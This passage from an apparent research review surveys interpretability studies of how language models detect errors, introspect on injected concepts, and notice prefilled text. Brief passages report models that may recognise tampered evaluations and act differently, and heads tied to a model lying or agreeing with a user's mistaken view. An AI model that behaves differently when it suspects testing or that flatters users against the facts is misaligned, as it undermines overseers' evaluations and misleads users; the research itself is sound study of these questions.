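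The brain evidence includes a similar failure, in which people overlook "Moses" in a question about Noah's Ark because the name fits the topic. In both cases, a match at one level lets through an error that a deeper check would reject. (The small N400 after a role reversal may have a similar cause, since the words still belong together.)

Newer evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond matching digits. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes deleting one intermediate value from the reasoning of Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, or replacing it with a wrong one. The wrong value gave the model something to continue from, and it did more harm than the missing value. When the change came late in the reasoning, the model still reached the right answer 98 percent of the time after a deletion, but only 35 percent after a replacement. It flagged the wrong values in only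 34 percent of cases, even though it could have checked them against the problem.

### The right sum arrives too late

All four models, including Qwen-2.5-1.5B, predicted the correct result of every equation when Bertolazzi and colleagues asked them to complete it, so an inability to add doesn't explain why Qwen missed the matching errors. The consistency heads were in lower and middle layers, while the circuits that did the addition were mostly in higher layers. A probe could read the correct result from the residual stream only in the higher layers, so the model compared the digits before it had the right sum.

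Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by moving the information to an earlier layer. They took the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of the equation's result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Qwen-2.5-1.5B then became much better at detecting the matching errors. They report an improvement of about 81 percent. If they mean percentage points, accuracy would have risen from 12 to about 93 percent. The model did not get much worse at detecting errors that appeared only in the equation's result.

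The choice of positions suggests why this worked. Qwen processes numbers one digit at a time. After it reads "5 + 8 = 1", its upper layers are preparing to predict a "3", but the next digit in the text is "6". Adding the earlier activity at the "6" gives later layers both the model's prediction and the digit it has just received, so they can compare the two.

This also means that surprisal could probably have revealed the error. If the model gave "3" a high probability, then "6" had a low one, and surprisal would have spiked at that digit. The model's verdict was wrong even though its own predictions contained evidence against it. Surprisal would not reveal the error if the model had predicted the wrong sum, and neither would comparing several of its answers if they all contained the same mistake.

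These results come from small models and very easy problems. Current models are far better at arithmetic, and many write out intermediate steps, which lets them redo the addition before they judge an answer. The matching-error problem could still arise when a model can do a calculation but doesn't repeat it while checking.

### Reading an error before the model writes it

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) looked for internal signs that a model is about to make a mistake of its own. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, they gave Gemma 2 2B additions of three-digit numbers, such as "327+471". They recorded the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer, and trained one probe to predict the first digit the model would write and another to predict the first digit of the correct sum.

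One of their probes treats the ten digits as points around a circle. It projects the activity x onto a plane with two learned vectors, w₁ and w₂, and converts the angle into a digit:

θ = atan2(w₁ · x, w₂ · x)

digit = θ · 10 / 2π

An angle of 108 degrees, for example, gives the digit 3. This probe and two others exceeded 90 percent accuracy in the last layers, both for the digit the model wrote and for the correct one. The model got about half of the additions wrong, so a probe with 90 percent accuracy overall must have predicted the correct digit in roughly 80 percent or more of the cases where the model was about to write a wrong one.

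Sun and colleagues think it is unlikely that the probe did the addition itself, using the two numbers in the prompt. Probes could already read those numbers at layer 5, with 88 to 100 percent accuracy for individual digits, but they couldn't recover the sum until much later layers. The researchers suggest that the deeper layers contain partial, noisy information about the sum, which a probe can use better than the model does when it produces its answer.

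Some error detectors compared the two probes' predictions and flagged the addition if they disagreed. Others were single probes trained to predict directly whether the model would be right. Most of these detectors exceeded 90 percent accuracy. Without further training, they reached about 85 percent on the individual steps of word problems that involved only addition.

A detector made of two probes compares the two answers outside the model, though. It shows that Gemma's activity contains both the answer it will give and information about the right one, but not that any part of Gemma compares them. When Sun and colleagues used a detector to flag steps in the word problems, 178 of the 200 flagged steps were wrong. When asked to redo the flagged steps, the model corrected at most 21 of the 178 wrong ones (11.8 percent), and with most versions of the request it left the correct ones unchanged.

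### An error direction in a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, and sometimes interrupt themselves with "Wait" to correct a mistake. The LessWrong post *finding an error detection feature in deepseek r1* describes a weekend project that looked for the cause of these self-corrections in a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The author cut off the model's solutions to math problems about halfway through, changed the last number to create an error, and measured how much more likely the model became to continue with words such as "Wait", "But" or "Actually".

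Subtracting the average activity before the change from the average activity after it gave a direction at layer 20. Patching only this direction reproduced most of the change in the model's next-word preferences. Holding it at a high value made the model start correcting steps that contained no mistake, while holding it at a low value made the model ignore real mistakes, including a statement that the capital of France is Tokyo.

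The author found that most of this direction's influence passed through later components, rather than directly making the word "Wait" more likely. Activity along it also rose at the wrong number itself, before the point where the model might begin a correction.

According to the author, the direction often became active on errors that the model never corrected, and one of these produced the highest value in the samples checked. Such a signal could reveal errors that the written reasoning leaves out, but the author did not measure how many errors it missed or how often it rose when nothing was wrong. The author also built the direction only from the 44 percent of altered solutions in which words like "Wait" became much more likely, so it may work best on errors that the model was already going to mention.

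### Does the signal help the model correct itself?

In a larger test, described in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-4B. On school-level word problems, the R1 models reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6 percent. Qwen3-4B corrected itself openly much more often. The silent corrections continued when the researchers hid the question from the model as it wrote its final answer, so it can't simply have solved the problem again from the beginning.

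Silent correction was much rarer when the models made their own mistakes. On the unaltered word problems, the R1 models gave the right final answer after only about 7 to 11 percent of wrong conclusions. One likely reason is that researchers can insert errors into problems the model can solve, whereas its own errors tend to occur on problems that are hard for it. A model may also detect that inserted text isn't its own, which is a different ability from checking an answer. A detector tested only on inserted errors may therefore appear more useful than it is.

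Phan and colleagues also derived a "critique vector" by comparing the model's activity during silent corrections with its activity in runs without an inserted error. Adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the altered word problems from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50 percent. Activity along this vector therefore affects whether the model recovers from an error.

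In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about a similar signal. Their probe distinguished right from wrong solutions by Qwen2.5-3B with an AUC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same for both, at 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. They tried four ways of using the signal to improve the model's answers, but none helped meaningfully. They call the signal diagnostic rather than causal, meaning that it indicates errors but doesn't correct them.

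The two groups probably measured different things. Yuan and colleagues' probe predicted whether a whole solution would fail. It had an AUC of 0.79 after only the first step, before any error appeared in the text, so at that point it may mostly have reflected the problem's difficulty. Difficulty isn't the whole explanation, though, because on 18 problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others, the probe still scored wrong solutions higher than correct ones (0.48 compared with 0.28). Phan and colleagues compared runs on the same question with and without an inserted error, which better isolates the response to the error.

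One of Yuan and colleagues' tests is also weaker than it seems. They mixed activity from correct solutions into activity from wrong ones, and the smaller model's accuracy fell to zero. The drop shows that the mixing disrupted the model, but it doesn't show that the error signal has no effect on the answer.

Even an accurate warning can do harm if the model responds badly to it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that asking a model to try again after a probe's warning corrected wrong reasoning and spoiled correct reasoning at similar rates.

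### Do these heads keep the same role elsewhere?

Kamath and colleagues named the concordance and discordance heads for what they did in the prompts studied, and warn that heads in general may do other things in other text. Later work supports this caution. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined other attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku across a wide range of text. One head, previously studied because it helped track line length, also connected the parts of long words and of years such as 1776. The head that selected the right option in multiple-choice questions had a broader role in copying relevant content from earlier in the text.

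Another head closely resembled a discordance head. Luger and colleagues tested it on 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. By chance, this would happen in only 20 percent.

In ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. Some of the head's strongest responses had nothing to do with places. In one, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", because an earlier head had written information about Zambia to that position. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, so the head was still responding to a mismatch, although the words it connected did not show it. Luger and colleagues did not examine the concordance heads in this way, and it is unclear how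 cleanly those heads would separate true from false statements outside short test prompts.

Checking heads also differ between tasks and models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identifies components that models use to evaluate answers. In Gemma-3-12B, disabling three attention heads among these components reduced accuracy at verifying answers to exam questions by 14 to 18 percentage points, but had no clear effect on two other sets of questions, which test reasoning and common sense. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling the only such head had no effect on any of the tests. In three other models, none of the components were attention heads.

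In some models, the attention heads that carry information about whether an answer is correct may not be the ones that compute it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examines heads in Gemma-2-2B that are active both when the model lies and when it agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. These heads attended to much the same positions whether the opinion was right or wrong. The information about correctness was already present at those positions, so some earlier component must have done the checking. In Haiku's concordance heads, by contrast, the match itself determines where the heads attend.

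Researchers also often trace a circuit using only prompts that the model answers correctly, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did, which can miss parts of the model that contribute to its errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested published and automatically discovered circuits for a task in which GPT-2 has to work out who is receiving something. In one standard test, the circuits reproduced at least 97 percent of the model's correct choices but only 11 to 42 percent of its errors. Adding some of the missing heads to one circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14 to 75 percent, so the original circuit lacked some of the heads that help produce the errors.

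The consistency heads led Bertolazzi and colleagues to predict that the models would miss errors when the two numbers in a faulty solution matched. The heads may not explain why Qwen-2.5-1.5B also failed on about 40 percent of the ordinary pairs, in which those numbers differed.

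## Can a model tell when its words or internal states have been altered?

Some models can, but unreliably. They often disown an out-of-place word that someone else has written into their turn. A few also report a concept that researchers have injected into their internal activity, though only in a minority of trials. Reporting that something has changed seems to depend on different parts of the model from naming what changed. Researchers disagree about whether these results show that a model monitors its own states. An injection disturbs a model in several ways, and some of these could make it report a change without any monitoring.

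### Words the model didn't choose

The prefill experiment in which Claude Opus 4.1 accepted or disowned the word "bread" is probably the most direct test so far of whether a model checks its own states. Lindsey repeated it with 50 sentences, each paired with a random word, asking Opus what the sentence brought to mind and filling in the random word as its answer. Another model counted how often Opus called the word an accident.

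Opus could have reached its verdict by rereading the sentence and working out what it would probably have said, or by using the prediction it had already computed just before the answer. An injection that leaves the text readable should mainly affect the second method. Lindsey injected the matching concept while Opus read the sentence, and Opus then called the word an accident less often.

The controls make this more convincing. In some trials, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept to check that the effect didn't come from just any disturbance to the model. Injecting the right concept too late, while the model was reading the question about its answer, did not reduce the apologies. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it.

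Lindsey suggests that concordance heads, which compare a stated answer with the question, might do this check by comparing the word in the model's turn with the model's earlier prediction, but nobody has yet traced the circuit in Opus. The model's explanations were also unreliable. When it accepted an inserted word, it made up a reason for having thought of it.

In the prefill test, injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the model's layers. When Lindsey asked Opus to report injected thoughts, injection worked best about two thirds of the way through, where it had no effect on the prefill test. Lindsey infers that the model may use different mechanisms to report a concept and to check its output against one. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because the best layer shows where later computations read the concept but not what they do with it.

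Longer insertions matter more in practice. Safety researchers often write or edit a model's earlier messages to see how it continues. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that such tests could be invalid if models recognise the tampering and act on it. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues), found that the ability to recognise tampering was shallow, varied between models and datasets, and rarely appeared unless someone asked.

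A model could also pass such a test without an own-state check. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tells a model there is a 50 percent chance that researchers wrote the beginning of its response, and suggests looking for abrupt changes of style or phrases it wouldn't naturally choose. A careful editor could look for the same things in someone else's text. High accuracy would then show that the model can recognize its own style, which is closer to a compatibility check.

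### Reporting an injected thought

In another experiment, Lindsey tested a change that left no trace in the text. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added a concept's activity pattern to the network, starting just before the question and continuing until the end of the answer.

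A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before using the concept's name. The order matters because a model can infer from its own output that something is wrong. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injection.

Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials with 50 different concepts, using the best layer and strength for the injection. This rate is informative because none of the standard Claude models falsely reported a detection in 100 trials without an injection. In most failed trials, the model denied detecting an injected thought. After an injection of "ocean", for example, its response was that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm, so the injection had affected the output without producing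 a correct report. Very strong injections made the responses incoherent.

Smaller models also show this ability. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) reports the same 20 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, although later work by the same group casts doubt on what a "yes" from that model means.

### A default "No" that the injection switches off

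*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how an injection leads to a report in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. The researchers injected 500 concepts, one at a time, usually at layer 37. They kept two questions apart by measuring

detection rate = P(model reports a thought | injection)

false-positive rate = P(model reports a thought | no injection)

A model can tell the two situations apart only if the first rate is higher than the second.

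The circuit they found has two stages. In later layers, from about layer 45, "gate" features promote the answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection and become less active when researchers add a concept, or subtract it, with increasing strength. A single feature can't easily respond this way, since it normally responds more and more strongly to change in one direction. The researchers therefore looked for simpler features upstream. They found "evidence carriers", which are most common just after the injection and each respond to change in a preferred direction. Some respond to a topic, such as geology when the injected concept is granite, and others to something more general, such as interjections. Together they suppress the gates:

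injected concept → evidence carriers rise → gates fall → "No" loses support → the model can report a thought

To test this, the researchers left the injection in place but returned the 200 leading gates to their normal activity, which reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Copying the gates' altered activity into runs with no injection made the model report a thought in up to 25.1 percent of trials. Cancelling the evidence carriers' response roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. By contrast, cancelling the features that most directly promoted "Yes" had no meaningful effect.

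The evidence is stronger for the gates than for individual carriers. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and changing a small group of them barely affected detection. The features also come from transcoders, which are trained separately to approximate part of each layer, so they may not match the model's own computation exactly.

Gemma's default "No" develops after its initial training on text. The base version claimed to detect a thought in 42.3 percent of trials without an injection and about as often in trials with one. To find out when this changes, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. False positives remained common after the stage in which the model learned to imitate good answers. They fell to about zero only after direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour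 the better one.

Training a model to compare better and worse answers seems to help it detect alterations. Starting from the imitation stage, the researchers trained one copy of OLMo with DPO on 5,000 pairs of answers, and its detection rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 14.4 percentage points. They trained another copy on only the preferred answers, and its detection rate fell 13.5 points below its false-positive rate. No single subject was necessary in the training pairs, so the ability seems to be a by-product of this kind of training. The experiments don't establish why the comparison has this effect.

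Later training also appears to suppress correct reports. Removing the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Adding a single learned vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train the vector, without any false positives. These results, like the signs of detection that fade in Qwen-32B's last layers, suggest that a model's reports can leave out much of what its internal activity contains.

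To test naming separately, the researchers wrote the start of Gemma's reply, saying that it had detected a thought about something, and let Gemma fill in the concept. Naming improved as they injected the concept in later layers, whereas detection peaked when they injected it in the middle layers. This comparison is hard to interpret on its own because, as *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports, the concept patterns in this model grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41, so the same multiplier adds much more activity in a later layer. The gate experiment avoids this problem by keeping the injection the same. Restoring the gates reduced naming only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent, while detection fell by about three quarters.

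### Whether something changed, and where

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the yes-or-no question with one that is harder to answer correctly by chance. They showed the model ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no earlier output of its own from which to infer the change.

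They then searched for attention heads that affected the answer. In the middle layers of each model, they chose 32 "gate heads", which influence whether the model reports a position at all. In a later layer, they found one or two "router heads", which help select the position. The gate heads are different from the gates in Gemma 3 27B, which are features that promote "No".

A crossed intervention separated the two roles. Zou and colleagues started with a run in which nothing had been injected. They gave the gate heads the outputs they had produced for an injection at one word, say the third, and gave the router heads their outputs for an injection at another, say the seventh. If both groups carried the same information, the answers should have been mixed. Instead, the models chose the routers' position far more often:

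| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection | Crossed: gates' position | Crossed: routers' position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% | 3% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% | 3% | 38% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% | 5% | 40% |

Restoring the gate heads to their normal outputs made the models give far fewer positions, even when the router heads kept their outputs from an injection. Information about the location can therefore be present in the model without reaching its answer.

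The accuracy figures are inflated because Zou and colleagues used the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier screening. This selection also affects their comparison with random patterns of the same size, which they did not screen in the same way. They take the near absence of correct answers with random patterns as evidence against a general anomaly detector, but the difference partly reflects the choice of concepts. Lindsey did get reports with random patterns in 9 of 100 trials, though only at about four times the usual strength.

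The injections in Llama and Gemma were also unusual because they came immediately after the first layer and were five or six times as large as the activity already there. This is more like garbling a word as the model reads it than planting a thought. Zou and colleagues checked that replacing a word in the list with the concept's name did not produce the same reports, so the models weren't just reacting to that name.

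*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that no single attention head mattered much in Gemma 3 27B, which seems to conflict with these results. The tasks probably explain the difference. In Zou's task, the injection is at an earlier word, so attention heads have to bring information about it to the point where the model answers. In the other task, the injection is already present at that point.

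### Noticing a change and guessing "apple"

If detection and naming are separate, a model should sometimes notice an injection and name the wrong concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found many such cases in tests of Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 percent of its coherent responses but named the right concept in only 1 to 14 percent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

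Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75 percent of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 percent. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "ice" for "snow". Instead, they mostly named common, concrete and pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the detection mechanism is content-agnostic, meaning that it detects a change without identifying the concept involved.

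They also tried to affect naming without affecting detection. In the original prompt, the model's turn contains the reply "Ok" before the question about injected thoughts. Replacing "Ok" with the name of the concept, such as "Bread", raised correct naming by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11. The out-of-place word caused no false positives in trials without an injection, so the models weren't simply treating an odd word in their own turn as a sign of an injected thought.

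In another test, the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. The timing of the answers fits this result. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the response, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Qwen apparently first decided that something had happened, and often reached the right concept only after the continuing injection had pushed its output toward it.

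*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure to reproduce these results, with no successes in 400 trials on the same Llama model. The two studies may not conflict, because the failed replication injected concepts at layers 70 to 100, while Lederman and Mahowald got their best results at layer 30 and found detection in only 4 percent of responses at layer 70.

### Does an injection just make "yes" more likely?

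A model might report an injected thought because the injection makes it more inclined to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey tested this by asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and injection did not make Opus say "yes" more often. But a model's leaning can change a great deal without changing its answer. If d is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and these are the only options, then

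P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose an injection raises d by 4 whatever the question. If the model is certain that humans can't breathe underwater, d might go from −10 to −6, which raises the probability of "yes" from 0.005 to 0.25 percent and leaves "no" as the likely answer. If it is less certain that nobody has injected a thought, d might go from −2 to 2, which raises the probability of "yes" from 12 to 88 percent and changes the likely answer from "no" to "yes".

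*Introspection or entropy?*, a critical replication, tested 14 open models and found that, on average, injecting a concept shifted the answer to "Did you detect an injected thought?" no more than the answers to questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", though individual models differed widely in both directions. The size of the shift depended mostly on how certain the model had been before the injection. Injection tended to move a strong "no" towards "yes" and a strong "yes" towards "no", so it seemed to make the models less certain of their answers in general. Once a model has said "yes", the continuing injection makes the concept's name a likely next word, which could also explain how models name the concept correctly.

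The author also asked models about one concept while injecting another. The models were no more likely to report detecting a thought about oceans when the injected concept was oceans than when it was masquerades. This counts against the idea that they recognise which concept was injected, but it is consistent with their detecting an injection without identifying its content.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), from the group that had reproduced Lindsey's 20 percent figure, found a similar problem in the same small Llama model. Stronger injections made the model more likely to answer "yes" in general, but not more sensitive to the question about injected thoughts. The paper acknowledges that much larger models such as Claude Opus 4 may not have this problem.

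Even in larger models, some of the reports probably come from bias. Lederman and Mahowald found that at many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At one of the better layers, it claimed in 29 percent of coherent responses to feel as though it had hands, and in 16 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it reported injections into itself more often than it made any of these other claims, so Lederman and Mahowald argue that there is a real effect beyond this bias.

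Several other results are hard to explain by bias alone. If one internal direction produced "yes", adding the difference between two concepts, A − B, and adding its reverse, B − A, should have opposite effects on the answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, and for 23 percent of them Gemma reported an injection in both cases. This rules out a single "yes" direction as the whole explanation. A general loss of certainty could still produce reports in both cases, but it can only bring the odds close to even, and Gemma reported an injection of "trees" in 97 percent of trials.

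Lederman and Mahowald also examined trials in which the models denied any injection. They converted the activity in the middle layers into word probabilities and found that injection often multiplied the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" by 10 to 1,000. For ordinary questions with the answer "no", injection lowered this ratio, whereas a general bias toward "yes" or a general loss of certainty would have raised it.

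Another way to avoid the problem is to ask the model where the change occurred. A commenter on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* proposed this after injecting concepts into one of five sentences. A model that had only become uncertain would spread its answers over the possible positions. In Zou's task, each position would then get at most about 10 percent of the answers, far below the 44 to 66 percent the models achieved.

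*Latent Introspection*, the study of Qwen-32B, responds that the critical replication kept the injection active while the model answered, which adds noise and makes the concept easy to name. The Qwen study stops the injection earlier, so later answers can depend only on the injection's stored effects. This is a good answer to the argument about naming, but Lederman and Mahowald caution that such effects may persist without the model recognising them as unusual.

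General bias therefore seems to explain many of the "yes" answers from small models, and some from large ones, but it doesn't explain how models locate an injection.

### Is it introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even a model that reliably detects injections might not be introspecting. Every task a language model performs depends on its internal activity. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its own internal representation of the review, but nobody calls that introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel reserve the word for a second-order process, which takes as input a representation of another computation in the same system and can be separated from that computation by researchers. The process and the computation should also fail differently. For example, a first-order failure produces a wrong answer, while a second-order failure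 might produce a right answer with the wrong level of confidence.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish a change in their internal activity from a strange prompt. In the "gaslight" condition, they left the activity alone and told the model in the text that it was obsessed with some concept. When the only options were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B often reported an injected thought here too. This is weak evidence of confusion, since the models had no better option for describing the prompt. When the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the injected thought, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened.

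Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect irregularities in general, whether in the text or their own activity. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't rule out separate internal signals for each. Llama and Gemma each favoured one answer regardless of the condition, and the results depended on the prompt's wording, so the models may have had trouble with the three-way question itself.

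They found a similar weakness in experiments where models learn to predict labels computed from their own activity. For some of these labels, a simple classifier that saw only the input did about as well as the model. When the researchers removed the connection between other labels and the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always guessing the most common label.

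Singh and colleagues call the work on evidence carriers and gates a first step towards the evidence they want, but say it doesn't show whether the circuit is second-order. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection. In their view, a report is introspective if it depends on the internal change, reaches the answer by an internal route, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. They argue that their gate heads meet the last condition, because the model can have information about the position and still answer "none".

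The gate heads show that something intervenes between the information and the report, but this could be an ordinary mechanism for choosing between "none" and the other options. Zou and colleagues' word replacements don't settle the question either, because the lists already consisted of unrelated words, and replacing one with another didn't make the text anomalous in the way the gaslight prompts did. Nobody has yet shown that disabling the gate heads removes reports of internal changes while leaving the model able to notice strange text.

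Part of the dispute is about what "introspection" means. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that introspection must give information about internal states more reliably than any method available to an outsider that takes the same amount of computation. On this definition, disowning "bread" isn't enough, since anyone reading the conversation could see that the word was out of place. Reporting an injection is a better candidate for introspection because the text contains no sign of the injection.

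### How far does this resemble the N400 and the P600?

Detection and naming resemble the N400 and the P600 in that one can change while the other stays almost the same. Stopping an injection early reduces naming more than detection, much as the word "menu" in a story where it doesn't fit enlarges the P600 but not the N400. The evidence from models is more direct because researchers can alter the gates themselves without changing anything else.

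However, the two splits separate different things. The N400 depends closely on a word's meaning, whereas a model with content-agnostic detection can notice a change but often can't say whether it concerned bread or snow. A model probably names the concept using much of the same machinery it uses whenever it talks about bread, so naming isn't a response to an anomaly. People who notice a semantic anomaly can usually explain it, as Bohan's readers did aloud. Lederman and Mahowald see a closer parallel in Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of introspection, in which people often make up the reasons for their own behaviour.

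The closest parallel in the brain research is Kuperberg's proposal that the P600 reflects a reader working out whether an error lies in the text or in their own processing. In Singh's three-way test, models had to make almost the same distinction and could not do it reliably.

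## How should a proposed consistency checker be tested?

Researchers should first test whether a proposed consistency checker's signal tracks incompatibility in sentences where the incompatible words aren't also the unrelated or improbable ones. They should then change the signal and see whether the model behaves as it would if it used that signal to check consistency. Few of the candidates described so far have passed both tests.

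### Naming a process from a signal

If an attention head responds strongly whenever a model reads a sentence like "He spread the warm bread with socks", that doesn't show that the head checks consistency. Concluding that it does would be an example of what Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls reverse inference. Researchers make this inference when they find activity in a brain area that was active during a certain mental process in earlier studies, and conclude that the same process is taking place. The conclusion doesn't follow, because other processes may activate that area too.

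Such activity can still be evidence. Bayes' theorem gives its strength:

odds of the process after seeing the activity = odds before × P(activity | process) / P(activity | no process)

Poldrack worked this out for Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe known for its role in language. In a database of 3,222 brain-imaging comparisons, the area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19 percent) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5 percent). Activity in Broca's area therefore multiplies the odds of language processing by only 2.3, which would raise an initial probability of 50 percent to 69 percent.

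The ratio depends on selectivity, meaning how rarely the area is active without the process. The ratio was 4.5 for a cube of brain 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. A single head or feature in a language model may also be more selective than a whole layer. Researchers can measure selectivity directly by running the model on large amounts of ordinary text, whereas Poldrack had to estimate it from published studies.

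### The Donkey Kong transistor

Better access to a system does not solve the problem by itself. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip that ran early Atari games. Jonas and Kording could record all 3,510 transistors perfectly, and they could check every conclusion because engineers already knew how the chip worked.

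Jonas and Kording found that some of the chip's transistors switched on more often when the last pixel drawn had a certain brightness, much as some neurons respond to particular sights. But none of the transistors they showed was directly involved in setting the brightness. They also removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three games. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Removing certain others individually stopped only one game, which might lead a researcher to conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. But the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needs and another does not.

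A chip differs from a brain in many ways, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge, but as with a language model, researchers can record and remove any part of it. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of running a whole game. The nearest equivalent for a consistency checker is a set of sentences that differ in compatibility and as little else as possible.

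### A crossed test set

Henson (2006) recommends "forward inference", looking for patterns of activity that competing theories predict differently. The main competing explanations here are that the signal tracks surprisal, association or incompatibility. The sentences in the table distinguish between them. The last column gives invented results for a "socks probe" trained only on sentences like the first two.

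| Sentence | Related words? | Surprisal | Compatible? | Flagged by the socks probe (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He spread the warm bread with butter | Yes | Low | Yes | 3% |
| He spread the warm bread with socks | No | High | No | 97% |
| He spread the warm bread with bakeries | Yes | High | No | 31% |
| He spread the warm bread with marrow | No | High | Yes | 82% |
| She asked which customer the waitress had served | Yes | Medium | Yes | 6% |
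| She asked which waitress the customer had served | Yes | Medium | No | 9% |
| Compared with Los Angeles, Reno lies further west | Yes | High | Yes | 38% |
| Compared with Los Angeles, Reno lies further east | Yes | Low | No | 12% |

The two sentences about Reno are a true statement that surprises most people and a false one that sounds familiar. The surprisal column shows what one might expect, but researchers should measure surprisal in the model they are testing, because it may have learned Reno's location very well.

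The socks probe is right 97 percent of the time on new sentences about butter and socks, but only 52.5 percent of the time on equal numbers of all eight types, barely better than guessing. This is probably because it responds more to whether an ending is related to the sentence than to whether it is compatible with it. On the bread sentences, the probe flags an average of 89.5 percent of the unrelated endings and 17 percent of the related ones, a difference of 72.5 percentage points. The difference between incompatible and compatible endings is only 21.5 points.

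A real test would need many sentences of each type. With 50 per type, a result near 50 percent would have a standard error of about 7 points, so researchers could distinguish 31 percent from 82 but not 6 from 9. Each critical word should also appear in a sentence that it fits, such as "He filled the bottom drawer with socks". Otherwise, the probe could just learn which words are usually wrong, a risk in the Phi-2 study. Researchers should also put all versions of a sentence in the same set, either training or test.

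Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, found a similar contrast in real models. They trained probes to tell plausible verbs from implausible ones, using sentences from Kim and Osterhout's experiment and from one by Chow's group. The probes distinguished "The hearty meal was devouring" from "The hearty meal was devoured" nearly perfectly, probably because the verb's ending was enough to identify the implausible sentence. When the verb stayed the same and only the roles changed, the probe for the smallest GPT-2 did little better than chance. Those for GPT-2 medium and BERT-large reached about 70 percent, and the one for RoBERTa reached 80 to 90 percent.

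### Lie detectors that detect something else

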